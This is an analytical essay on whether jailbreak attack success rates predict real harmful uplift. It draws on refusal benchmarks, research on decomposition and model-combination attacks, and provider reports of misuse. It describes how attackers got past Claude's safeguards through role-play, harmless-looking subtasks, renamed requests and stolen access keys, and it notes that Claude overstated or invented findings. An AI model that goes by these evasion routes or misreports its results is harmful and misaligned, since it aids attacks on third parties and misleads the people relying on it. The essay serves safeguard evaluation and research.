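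Youden's J does not measure harmful uplift either. It penalises refusing a harmless request as heavily as it rewards refusing a dual-use one, so Grok 4.20 scores higher than Opus 4.7 despite letting through 18.3% of the dual-use requests, when Opus 4.7 let through none. That weighting may suit a laboratory choosing a research assistant. Someone who cares only about misuse would rank Opus 4.7 higher, and would also want to know how both models respond to jailbreaks, which the benchmark did not use.

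The labels are also open to dispute. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of the time on 15 separate requests with an explicitly harmful aim, so its low refusal rate on dual-use requests may be because it classified them as legitimate research. One of those dual-use requests was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) classes a very similar task, designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as routine work because it resembles antivenom development. Refusing such a task therefore counts as good discrimination in the first benchmark but as strictness towards legitimate science in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

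Wintermute and colleagues tested whether safeguards respond to the danger of a task or to its wording. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research, many with alarming vocabulary, and 46 fictional tasks with ordinary wording and a hazard concealed in the attached data. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on both sets. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

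Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to a shared sensitivity to surface wording. A simpler explanation, that some companies are stricter about all biology, would also fit the correlation. Neither explanation involves the systems recognising the concealed hazards, and the provider's filter made most refusals before the model could reason. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused 4%.

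Filters can rely on crude cues. An experimental filter in Mahato's study intervened on 72% of legitimate biology questions, and when Mahato removed its check for numbered steps, 37.3% of its decisions changed.

The hypothetical filter that targeted crude wording cut bypasses by more than half but let most of the experts through. BioSecBench-Refusal suggests that real filters share this weakness. However, Wintermute and colleagues counted any attempt at an answer as acceptance and did not test whether the answers would have helped anyone.

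### Help that needs no bypass

A model can help with a harmful project without ever answering a question it should refuse. A user can ask about separate parts of the project and combine the answers, just as a cook can copy a restaurant's secret sauce by asking about thickeners, acidity and spices.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that safety tests should therefore measure what the person asking has learned, and not whether each answer was permissible. They start with the probability that the person gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question, before and after using the model:

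leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) ÷ p(before)]

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% in a person's chance of being right scores about 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but only the first leaves the person likely to be right. Like uplift, the measure depends on what the person knew at the start.

Glukhov and colleagues used a small language model in place of a person and a larger, filtered model as the source. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, permitted answers produced roughly twice as much leakage as a standard automated jailbreak (0.95 against 0.43 with one small model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another). In chemistry, the advantage was statistically clear with only one of the two small models. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out a project, but the comparison shows that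 permitted answers can transfer more knowledge than a jailbreak that a benchmark would count.

A user can also get harmful help by combining several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often does not. The capable model did only work that looked legitimate. On 300 tasks requiring code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, but together they succeeded 42.7% of the time.

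How much of that gain counts as uplift depends on the alternatives. When Jones and colleagues replaced Opus with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, the pair still succeeded 39.0% of the time, so Opus added little over a cheaper model. They did not test whether an attacker could have started from code already on the internet, and they used another language model to judge the results. Even so, a jailbreak test of Claude 3 Opus on these tasks would have shown a success rate of zero, even though the model contributed to the pair's successes.

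This breaks Prentice's condition 4, which requires people with the same value of the surrogate to have the same chance of the outcome under either treatment. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a harmful task with the internet alone, 18% if a model also answers their harmless-looking questions, and 30% if it answers the forbidden request. Two safeguards block every forbidden request, but the second also detects suspicious series of harmless-looking questions and stops the model from answering them. The bypass rate is zero under both, but uplift is eight percentage points under the first and zero under the second.

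A developer could still use the bypass rate as a surrogate when ranking two safeguards that treat harmless questions alike, because the one with fewer bypasses leaves less uplift. In this example, each ten-point cut in the bypass rate removes 1.2 points of uplift, compared with two points if blocked users had only the internet to fall back on. However, a bypass rate of zero would not mean that the model gives no harmful help.

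Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard that guarantees a limit on leakage through this route must also make the model less useful to legitimate users. RefusalBench counts every refusal of a harmless request as an error, but some of those requests could be parts of a harmful project.

### Bypasses and harm in recorded cases

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used role-play to get past Claude's refusals and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful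 of successful intrusions.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting login details that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. They were evidently skilled enough to do so, but a novice with the same bypass might not have been.

This campaign bypassed Claude's safeguards and harmed some targets, but most had no confirmed intrusion. A jailbreak benchmark would have counted Claude's cooperation against every target as a success.

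Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes more cases. The table lists six of them alongside the 2025 campaign.

| Case | Refusals bypassed? | Claude's contribution | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Yes | Most of the hands-on work | Invented and overstated findings | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
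| Russian espionage | Not stated | Building and repairing tools, phishing, sorting stolen data | No major failure reported | Theft of email from at least eight organisations |
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Not stated | Finding ways in, bulk data theft | No major failure reported | Over a terabyte stolen from one company |
| Lone political hacker | Not stated | Writing tools, directing other AI agents | Many targets not entered | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
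| Criminal targeting AI companies | Not stated | Repeated intrusion attempts | Never reached the unreleased model it wanted | Theft of an AI vendor's access keys |
| Propaganda in the Central African Republic | In part | Scripts, posts, staff management | Claude refused the most aggressive request | Daily radio broadcasts |
| Fake news sites run for clients | Not stated | At least 8,913 articles | Little audience | No sign of wider spread |

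Only the Chinese campaign is a clear case of a bypass followed by serious harm. In the four other hacking cases, Anthropic describes what Claude did and what the attackers took, but not whether Claude ever refused. The attackers may have used jailbreaks, or they may have asked for work that resembled ordinary security testing. They did harm with Claude's help, but it is unclear whether a bypass led to it.

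Some of the attackers also used other people's access keys, which weakens any control based on who the user is, because the activity appears to come from the keys' legitimate owners. The lone hacker worked for a month on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and some of the extortionists switched to their victims' keys. An attack success rate does not measure this, because the prompts and the model's answers can be the same whoever's key is used.

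The fake news operation is the closest to a complete example of a bypass that produced no useful result, if Claude should have refused to write the articles. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce articles in about 20 languages for some 70 websites, and most attracted little attention from real readers. But many of the requests were to rewrite news stories, which a newspaper might also ask for, so whether each answer counts as a bypass depends on how much of the deception was visible to Claude.

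The propaganda operation is the nearest example of harm without a bypass. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write material for a radio station that posed as independent, and Anthropic reports no bypass for most of this work. When Claude objected to a political test in a staff-grading scheme, the operator gave the test a neutral name and kept it. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. That refusal may have protected the people involved, although the broadcasts continued. The safeguard's benefit in this case was to change the kind of harm, which a simple count of refusals would not show.

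Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes an extortion case from August 2025 in which Claude analysed stolen financial data to set the ransom and wrote alarming notes for the victims' screens. Working out what a company can afford to pay is ordinary financial analysis unless the model's input shows that the data are stolen. The description of Claude's part does not make clear whether the criminals had to overcome a refusal, so the case is hard to classify.

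### Why case records cannot supply a rate

All these cases come from a single provider, which can record only the misuse it notices. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or investigators had identified them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools, including malware. If requests for malware are easier to detect than other misuse, the share among all attackers is lower. Sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers in the Chinese campaign, but someone who needs only three good answers leaves much less evidence.

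The provider then chooses what to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Together, detection and publication can make harm look much more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 accounts get past a model's safeguards and 20 of them cause serious harm. The provider detects 15 of those 20 and 100 of the other 980, then publishes eight harmful cases and two harmless ones. Harm follows in 80% of the published cases, compared with 2% of all accounts that got past the safeguards.

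It is also a mistake to treat an absence of recorded cases as evidence of safety. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. Effective safeguards would produce this result, but so would a failure to detect misuse. Attackers also had little time to use Fable 5 in the period covered, because it was released only in June 2026 and was unavailable for more than two weeks soon afterwards.

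Stopping misuse early also makes its potential harm harder to measure. Anthropic shut down the fake news network before it could build a real audience, so its small readership does not show that the articles were useless. In influence operations, Anthropic also cannot track material after it leaves Claude and has to rely on outside research to judge how far it spread.

Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as the harm attackers caused with AI beyond what they would have caused without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. It can observe only what they did with AI. According to Anthropic, the Russian group is probably one that other investigators already track. A capable spying service would have stolen some of the same data anyway. Nobody knows how many targets the lone hacker would have managed with ordinary software or another model, although 42 looks like far more than one person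 could handle. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to establish such baselines, and that developers cannot monitor how people use models with published weights. An attacker whom Anthropic bans can switch to one of those models, where developers cannot record the misuse.

Still, the cases show a kind of uplift that most trials do not measure. Anthropic found that the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that AI mainly reduced the labour they required. Suppose an attacker breaks into 15% of targets with or without a model, but can try 40 targets a month with it and only four without. A trial that gives each participant one task would show no effect, because the uplift per target is zero, yet expected break-ins would rise from 0.6 to 6 a month.

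Records from outside the companies could correct some of these biases, but few exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses include cases where someone gave up after a model refused. Published accounts almost never describe these cases, so nobody can compare what these people achieved with what similar people achieved after bypassing the safeguards.

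## How the surrogate could be validated, and what it can support until then

Researchers can make that comparison by randomly assigning people to different safeguards, but not from records of misuse. Each comparison of two safeguards gives a pair of estimated effects, one on bypass and one on uplift. Validating jailbreak success as a surrogate requires many such pairs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a collection of them.

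Companies that build ordinary products on language models have a similar problem. They score each product change on a set of test tasks and want to know whether a better score means real users will be better off. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, applies medicine's trial-level method to this question. Each product change counts as a trial, the test score is the surrogate, and the result of a randomised experiment on users is the true endpoint.

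### Validity within a trial and across trials

Most studies of jailbreak judges test whether the judges agree with human labels on single answers. A developer cannot use that agreement to predict how a new safeguard will change uplift. Prentice's condition 4, which concerns individual users within one trial, does not allow that prediction either. Schultzberg proves that this condition can hold without trial-level surrogacy, and vice versa.

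The first half of the proof can be turned into four invented trials of safeguards, each on a different task.

| Task | Fall in bypass rate | Effect of an answer on a user's chance of success | Change in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | +50 points | −10 points |
| B | 40 points | +25 points | −10 points |
| C | 20 points | −50 points | +10 points |
| D | 40 points | −25 points | +10 points |

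On tasks C and D the model's answers are wrong and waste the user's time. Within each trial, an answer helps or hinders the user as much under the new safeguard as under the old one, so condition 4 holds and the change in bypass explains the whole effect. Across the trials, though, uplift falls on one task and rises on another when bypass falls by 20 points, and the same happens when it falls by 40 points. Someone who knew only the bypass rates could not predict even the direction of the effect.

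For the other half, suppose that a developer's stricter filters also make the remaining answers worse, so that uplift always falls by two points for every ten-point fall in the bypass rate. Users who get an answer now have different chances of success depending on the filter, so condition 4 fails, but the bypass rate still predicts uplift perfectly. Researchers therefore don't have to trace everything that happens between a bypass and its consequences, though they do need enough trials of safeguards that work in similar ways.

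Pooling different kinds of safeguard can make a useless surrogate look good. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score's R² is zero within each group but 0.81 across the pooled data, because one group has larger average effects on both measures. For example, small edits to a model's refusal instructions might barely affect bypass or uplift, while new filtering systems greatly reduce both. The pooled data would show a strong relationship, but it wouldn't help a developer choose between two filtering systems. Researchers therefore have to decide which safeguards to group together before they look at the results.

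### Noise and uneven judges

Even a good surrogate will look poor if the trials are small. Schultzberg shows that random error shrinks the relationship in a predictable way:

observed R² = reliability of the surrogate × reliability of the outcome × true R²

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between the changes rather than from sampling error. In Schultzberg's example, the reliabilities are 0.8 for the test score and 0.5 for the outcome, and the true R² is 0.6. The observed R² is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which most readers would take as evidence of a weak surrogate.

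Researchers can estimate the sampling error from the size of each trial and subtract it. In simulations with 200 changes, this removed most of the bias. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. When Schultzberg set their correlation to 0.3, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated at 0.86. The errors could easily be correlated in a jailbreak trial if researchers counted bypasses in the same conversations that participants used for the task. An arm that happened to contain a few very persistent people would have more bypasses and more task successes. Measuring the bypass rate in a separate test avoids this problem.

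A judge's errors can make an improvement look like a decline if its accuracy differs between two versions of a system. If it is equally accurate for both, its errors only make the measured effect smaller. Suppose the true share of good answers rises from 63% in the old version to 65% in the new one. For the old version, the judge passes 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones. If it still rejects 95% of bad answers from the new version but passes only 87% of good ones, the measured share falls from 58.55% to 58.3%. A real gain of two points is then measured as a loss of a quarter of a point, and a larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain.

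A safeguard that makes answers vaguer or oddly formatted could well change how often the judge detects answers that are useful to an attacker. The bypass rate would then fall partly because the judge detects fewer of them. To correct for this, researchers need human labels on samples of answers from the model with and without the safeguard.

### Rechecking a surrogate that is already in use

A developer who trusted the bypass rate would adopt safeguards that clearly reduced it and stop running uplift trials on them. If engineers then began tuning safeguards to the attacks in the benchmark, the bypass rate could keep falling while uplift stayed the same, and nobody would notice because the developer would have no uplift data on those safeguards.

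Schultzberg simulated a company in this position. Its rule was meant to limit useless or harmful changes to 10% of those it adopted on test scores alone. Partway through, some changes began to raise the score without helping users, and the share of bad adoptions rose to 31%. When the company monitored only the changes that still went to a full experiment, it detected the problem in just 1.7% of simulated runs. When it also ran experiments on a random 40% of the adopted changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 rounds of decisions. Uplift trials are expensive compared with experiments on website users, however, so few developers could afford to audit safeguards at that rate.

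The paper's one test on real data used 183 experiments with headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023. Under the fitted rule, the clarity score would have had to rise by 134 points for a headline to be approved without an experiment, but the scale only goes up to 100. The result has no bearing on whether jailbreak success predicts uplift, because these are not safety data and a clear headline may well attract fewer clicks than a teasing one. It does show that the method can reject a precisely measured surrogate.

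### A trial on harmless tasks

Researchers could collect the missing pairs using harmless tasks. They would choose computer tasks with known answers, such as finding the fault in a large spreadsheet or setting up a mail server. They would then make a model refuse to help with these tasks, as Nikolić and colleagues did with maths, and randomly assign participants to four arms.

| Arm | What participants can use |
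|---|---|
| Internet only | Web search without AI |
| Safeguarded model | The refusing model and a standard set of jailbreak prompts |
| Degraded answers | A model that never refuses, but answers as badly as it does under those jailbreaks |
| Helpful-only model | The same model with no refusals and no loss of quality |

The difference between the helpful-only and internet-only arms is the most uplift that a safeguard could remove. Comparing degraded answers with the helpful-only model's answers shows how much of that uplift is lost because jailbroken answers are worse. The safeguarded arm also includes the loss from refusals. With only two arms, researchers could see that a safeguard worked, but not whether it worked by refusing or by making the answers worse. Giving everyone the same jailbreak prompts keeps differences in jailbreaking skill from obscuring the safeguard's effect.

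The team would then repeat the safeguarded arm with other safeguards, such as stricter refusal training or a filter on the model's output. If all the arms run at the same time, the safeguarded arms can share the other three. A chance error in a shared arm shifts every safeguard's measured effect by the same amount, so it doesn't change the correlation. The model must also stay the same throughout, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing its version.

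**How many people.** The approximate number of participants per arm needed to tell two success rates apart, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In the Active Site laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 317 people per arm, or about 540 at the stricter significance level of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. The trial had 76 and 77 people in its two arms. Hong and colleagues had calculated that about 75 per arm would be enough, because they expected far more people to finish and a much larger effect.

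Comparing safeguards is even harder because the differences are smaller. If a helpful-only model raised completion to 13.2% and a safeguard removed half of that uplift, completion would be 9.9%. A trial would need about 1,470 people per arm to distinguish those two rates.

Trials with easier tasks need fewer participants. Suppose 30% of people succeed with the internet alone and 60% succeed with the helpful-only model. A safeguard that halves the uplift would lower the model group's success rate to 45%. Detecting that drop would take about 170 people per arm, or 680 across all four arms. Gupta and colleagues ran Amazon's large-scale trial with three groups of participants in each of four weapons domains, so a large developer or a government institute could probably run a first trial of this size.

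Testing 20 safeguards would take 3,910 people, or fewer if each person could attempt several unrelated tasks, and 20 is still a small sample. If researchers found an R² of 0.6 across 20 safeguards, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.82, even if each safeguard's effect were measured without error. With 100 safeguards, it would run from about 0.47 to 0.71. In Schultzberg's simulations with data on 100 past changes, a rule meant to keep bad adoptions below 5% failed to do so in 20% of the simulated datasets.

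A strong correlation would support using bypass rates to compare safeguards, but only safeguards of the kinds tested and only for computer tasks like those in the trial. Extending the conclusion to laboratory work would take laboratory trials. The results might also not carry over to real attacks, because participants following instructions may not behave as attackers do, and some models give subtly worse answers when a request is really dangerous.

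### What a clean test can establish

Without such trials, attack success rates can still support some narrower claims. The clearest of these are about tests in which no attack succeeds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a result provides, using a common benchmark of 520 harmful requests.

If a model gives harmful answers at rate p, and the requests are independent, the chance that it gives none across 520 requests is (1 − p)^520. This chance is 5% when p is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A developer whose model passes all 520 requests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its rate of harmful answers to requests like these is below 0.57%.

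Passing the benchmark is weak evidence against rare failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 still has a 59.4% chance of passing. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 requests, compared with 299 for a model that gives a harmful answer to one in 100. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They can work well for common failures, but no benchmark of practical size could provide much reassurance about the rarest ones.

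The upper limit on the harm rate also limits uplift. For a person who sends one request and gains nothing from a refusal, uplift cannot exceed 0.57 percentage points, however good the answer would have been. But someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 44% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A clean test is therefore much more reassuring if the developer also closes accounts after a few suspicious requests.

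Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, which weakens the result further. By Kaur's formula, 520 requests in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The limit covers only the attacks that the testers tried, so the success rate of a new method remains unmeasured. An attacker who asks permitted questions does not need a bypass.

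### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Testers usually prefer attacks that succeed often. Kaur argues that what matters is how differently an attack performs on unsafe and safe models. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from a safe one. If the procedure fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

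(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If unsafe models respond harmfully to one in 1,000 requests and safe models to one in 2,000, an automated benchmark would need about 4,400 requests without a harmful response to lower the odds as much. If a second team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure reduces the odds only by a third. The published attack success rate against unsafe models would be 90% for both teams.

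The same reasoning applies when an attack works. A success by the first team raises the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, while a success by the second raises them by a factor of about 1.06. If "unsafe" means that the model gives harmful uplift, many jailbreak tests are probably like the second team's, because they also succeed against models that lack dangerous capabilities. For example, the bypass of Fable 5 produced findings that less capable models could reproduce without a jailbreak.

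Kaur's rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones is difficult. To estimate q₁, testers need a model known to be unsafe, such as a version with weakened safeguards. To estimate q₀, they need a model known to be safe, and showing that a model is safe in terms of uplift would take a human trial. Testers can also exaggerate their evidence by counting every prompt in an expert's campaign as a separate attempt, even though 100 prompts that each build on the last reply are a single attempt.

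### A warning or an estimate

Some researchers treat any reliable jailbreak as a warning, because the jailbroken model may keep its capabilities. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* supports this view with experiments, at least for recent Claude models. The paper advises frontier developers not to base a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low) on the assumption that jailbreaks will degrade the model's answers. It also advises that risk assessments not discount the uplift from a jailbroken model unless someone has tested that model with that attack on that kind of task.

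Other evidence shows that bypassing a model's safeguards is a poor estimate of harm. In the Active Site trial, access to models with their classifiers off did not significantly change how many novices finished. Attacks with similar success rates can also differ enormously in how many of the model's answers remain correct.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a warning does not have to be proportional to the danger. How seriously to take it depends on how much uplift the model provides without its safeguards. If a trial with a helpful-only model finds little uplift, jailbreaks can't give those users much on those tasks, however often they succeed. If it finds a lot, the developer should assume that a reliable bypass is dangerous until tests show otherwise. Without such a trial, the case for caution depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Kaur gives the example of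 a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is safe. That regulator should want evidence strong enough to shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 9,204 clean requests at a harm rate of one in 1,000.

The precautionary argument justifies concern when an attack succeeds, but not the assumption that harm falls in proportion to the success rate. A developer that reduces the rate from 40% to 4% has made its model harder to misuse, but has not shown that uplift fell by 90%.

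### Better surrogates

Scoring attacks by correct answers instead of bypasses would stop an attack that produces confident nonsense from ranking above one that produces fewer but better answers. But a model's accuracy can still overstate what its users achieve, as it did for the novices tested by Zhang and colleagues. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, the model alone, and people with the model.

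**Completeness.** Testers can also compare a jailbroken answer with one from a helpful-only version of the same model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of Anthropic's filters, attackers earned a payment once their answers had half the detail of the helpful-only model's. This comparison distinguishes information the safeguard removed from information the model could not provide. But the missing half might contain the one step that matters, or only background. The payment rule also gave attackers no reason to seek more than half the detail. And because the scale is relative to each model, half the detail of a strong model's answer may be more useful than a weak model's full answer.

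The same paper tries to connect its results to uplift with a simple model in which a project has many steps and the attacker needs help with each. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the filters at each of ten steps, the chance of getting past them at all ten is about 0.1%. The paper suggests that the filters could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects, but calls the model illustrative because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The independence assumption fails badly for a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, because an attacker who finds one can use it at all ten steps.

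A success rate measured with a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much time or money a jailbreak takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so recording only whether experts eventually succeeded would show no difference between the two.

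Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measure the effort of finding a jailbreak in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests of four frontier models. They count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. They tried random combinations of known techniques and estimate that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost for those models is at least about $14,000.

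Dollar costs are easier to relate to real attackers than percentages are. Almost anyone can afford $58, but a determined amateur might also have $14,000. The true cost for the two stronger models could also be far higher, or it could be lower with a method FAR.AI did not try. Only the person who finds the jailbreak has to pay. Once they post it online, everyone else can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

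Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn attackers' time into an estimate of uplift. Expert testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. This produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer then adds those hours to the time that the project would have taken with an unprotected model:

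total time = time with an unprotected model + time spent getting past safeguards

Suppose a novice using a model without safeguards must work for 30 days to have any chance of completing a harmful project, and then has a 20% chance. Getting past the safeguards adds 60 days. Half of the people who try would keep going for 30 days, but only 5% for 90, so 10% succeed without safeguards and 1% with them. If 0.5% would have succeeded with no model, the safeguards cut uplift from 9.5 percentage points to 0.5. A test with unlimited attempts would still show a jailbreak success rate of 100%, because the 5% who persist eventually get every answer they want.

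The estimate of how long people would persist is the weakest part of this calculation. Clymer and colleagues would take it from surveys of experts, and they describe their method as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The method also suits slow projects better than harms that take only one or two answers. They want testing to continue for as long as the model is available, because a published jailbreak can suddenly cut the extra 60 days to almost nothing. In one of their simulations, risk crossed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would have acted in time.

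*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting compliance, severity, cost and sensitivity to test settings separately, because a combined score would hide which of them had changed. Separate measures would also help validate the surrogate, since researchers could see which measure best predicts the change in uplift. With little extra work, the proposed trial on harmless tasks could record correct answers, completeness and attackers' time for each safeguard, alongside the bypass rate.
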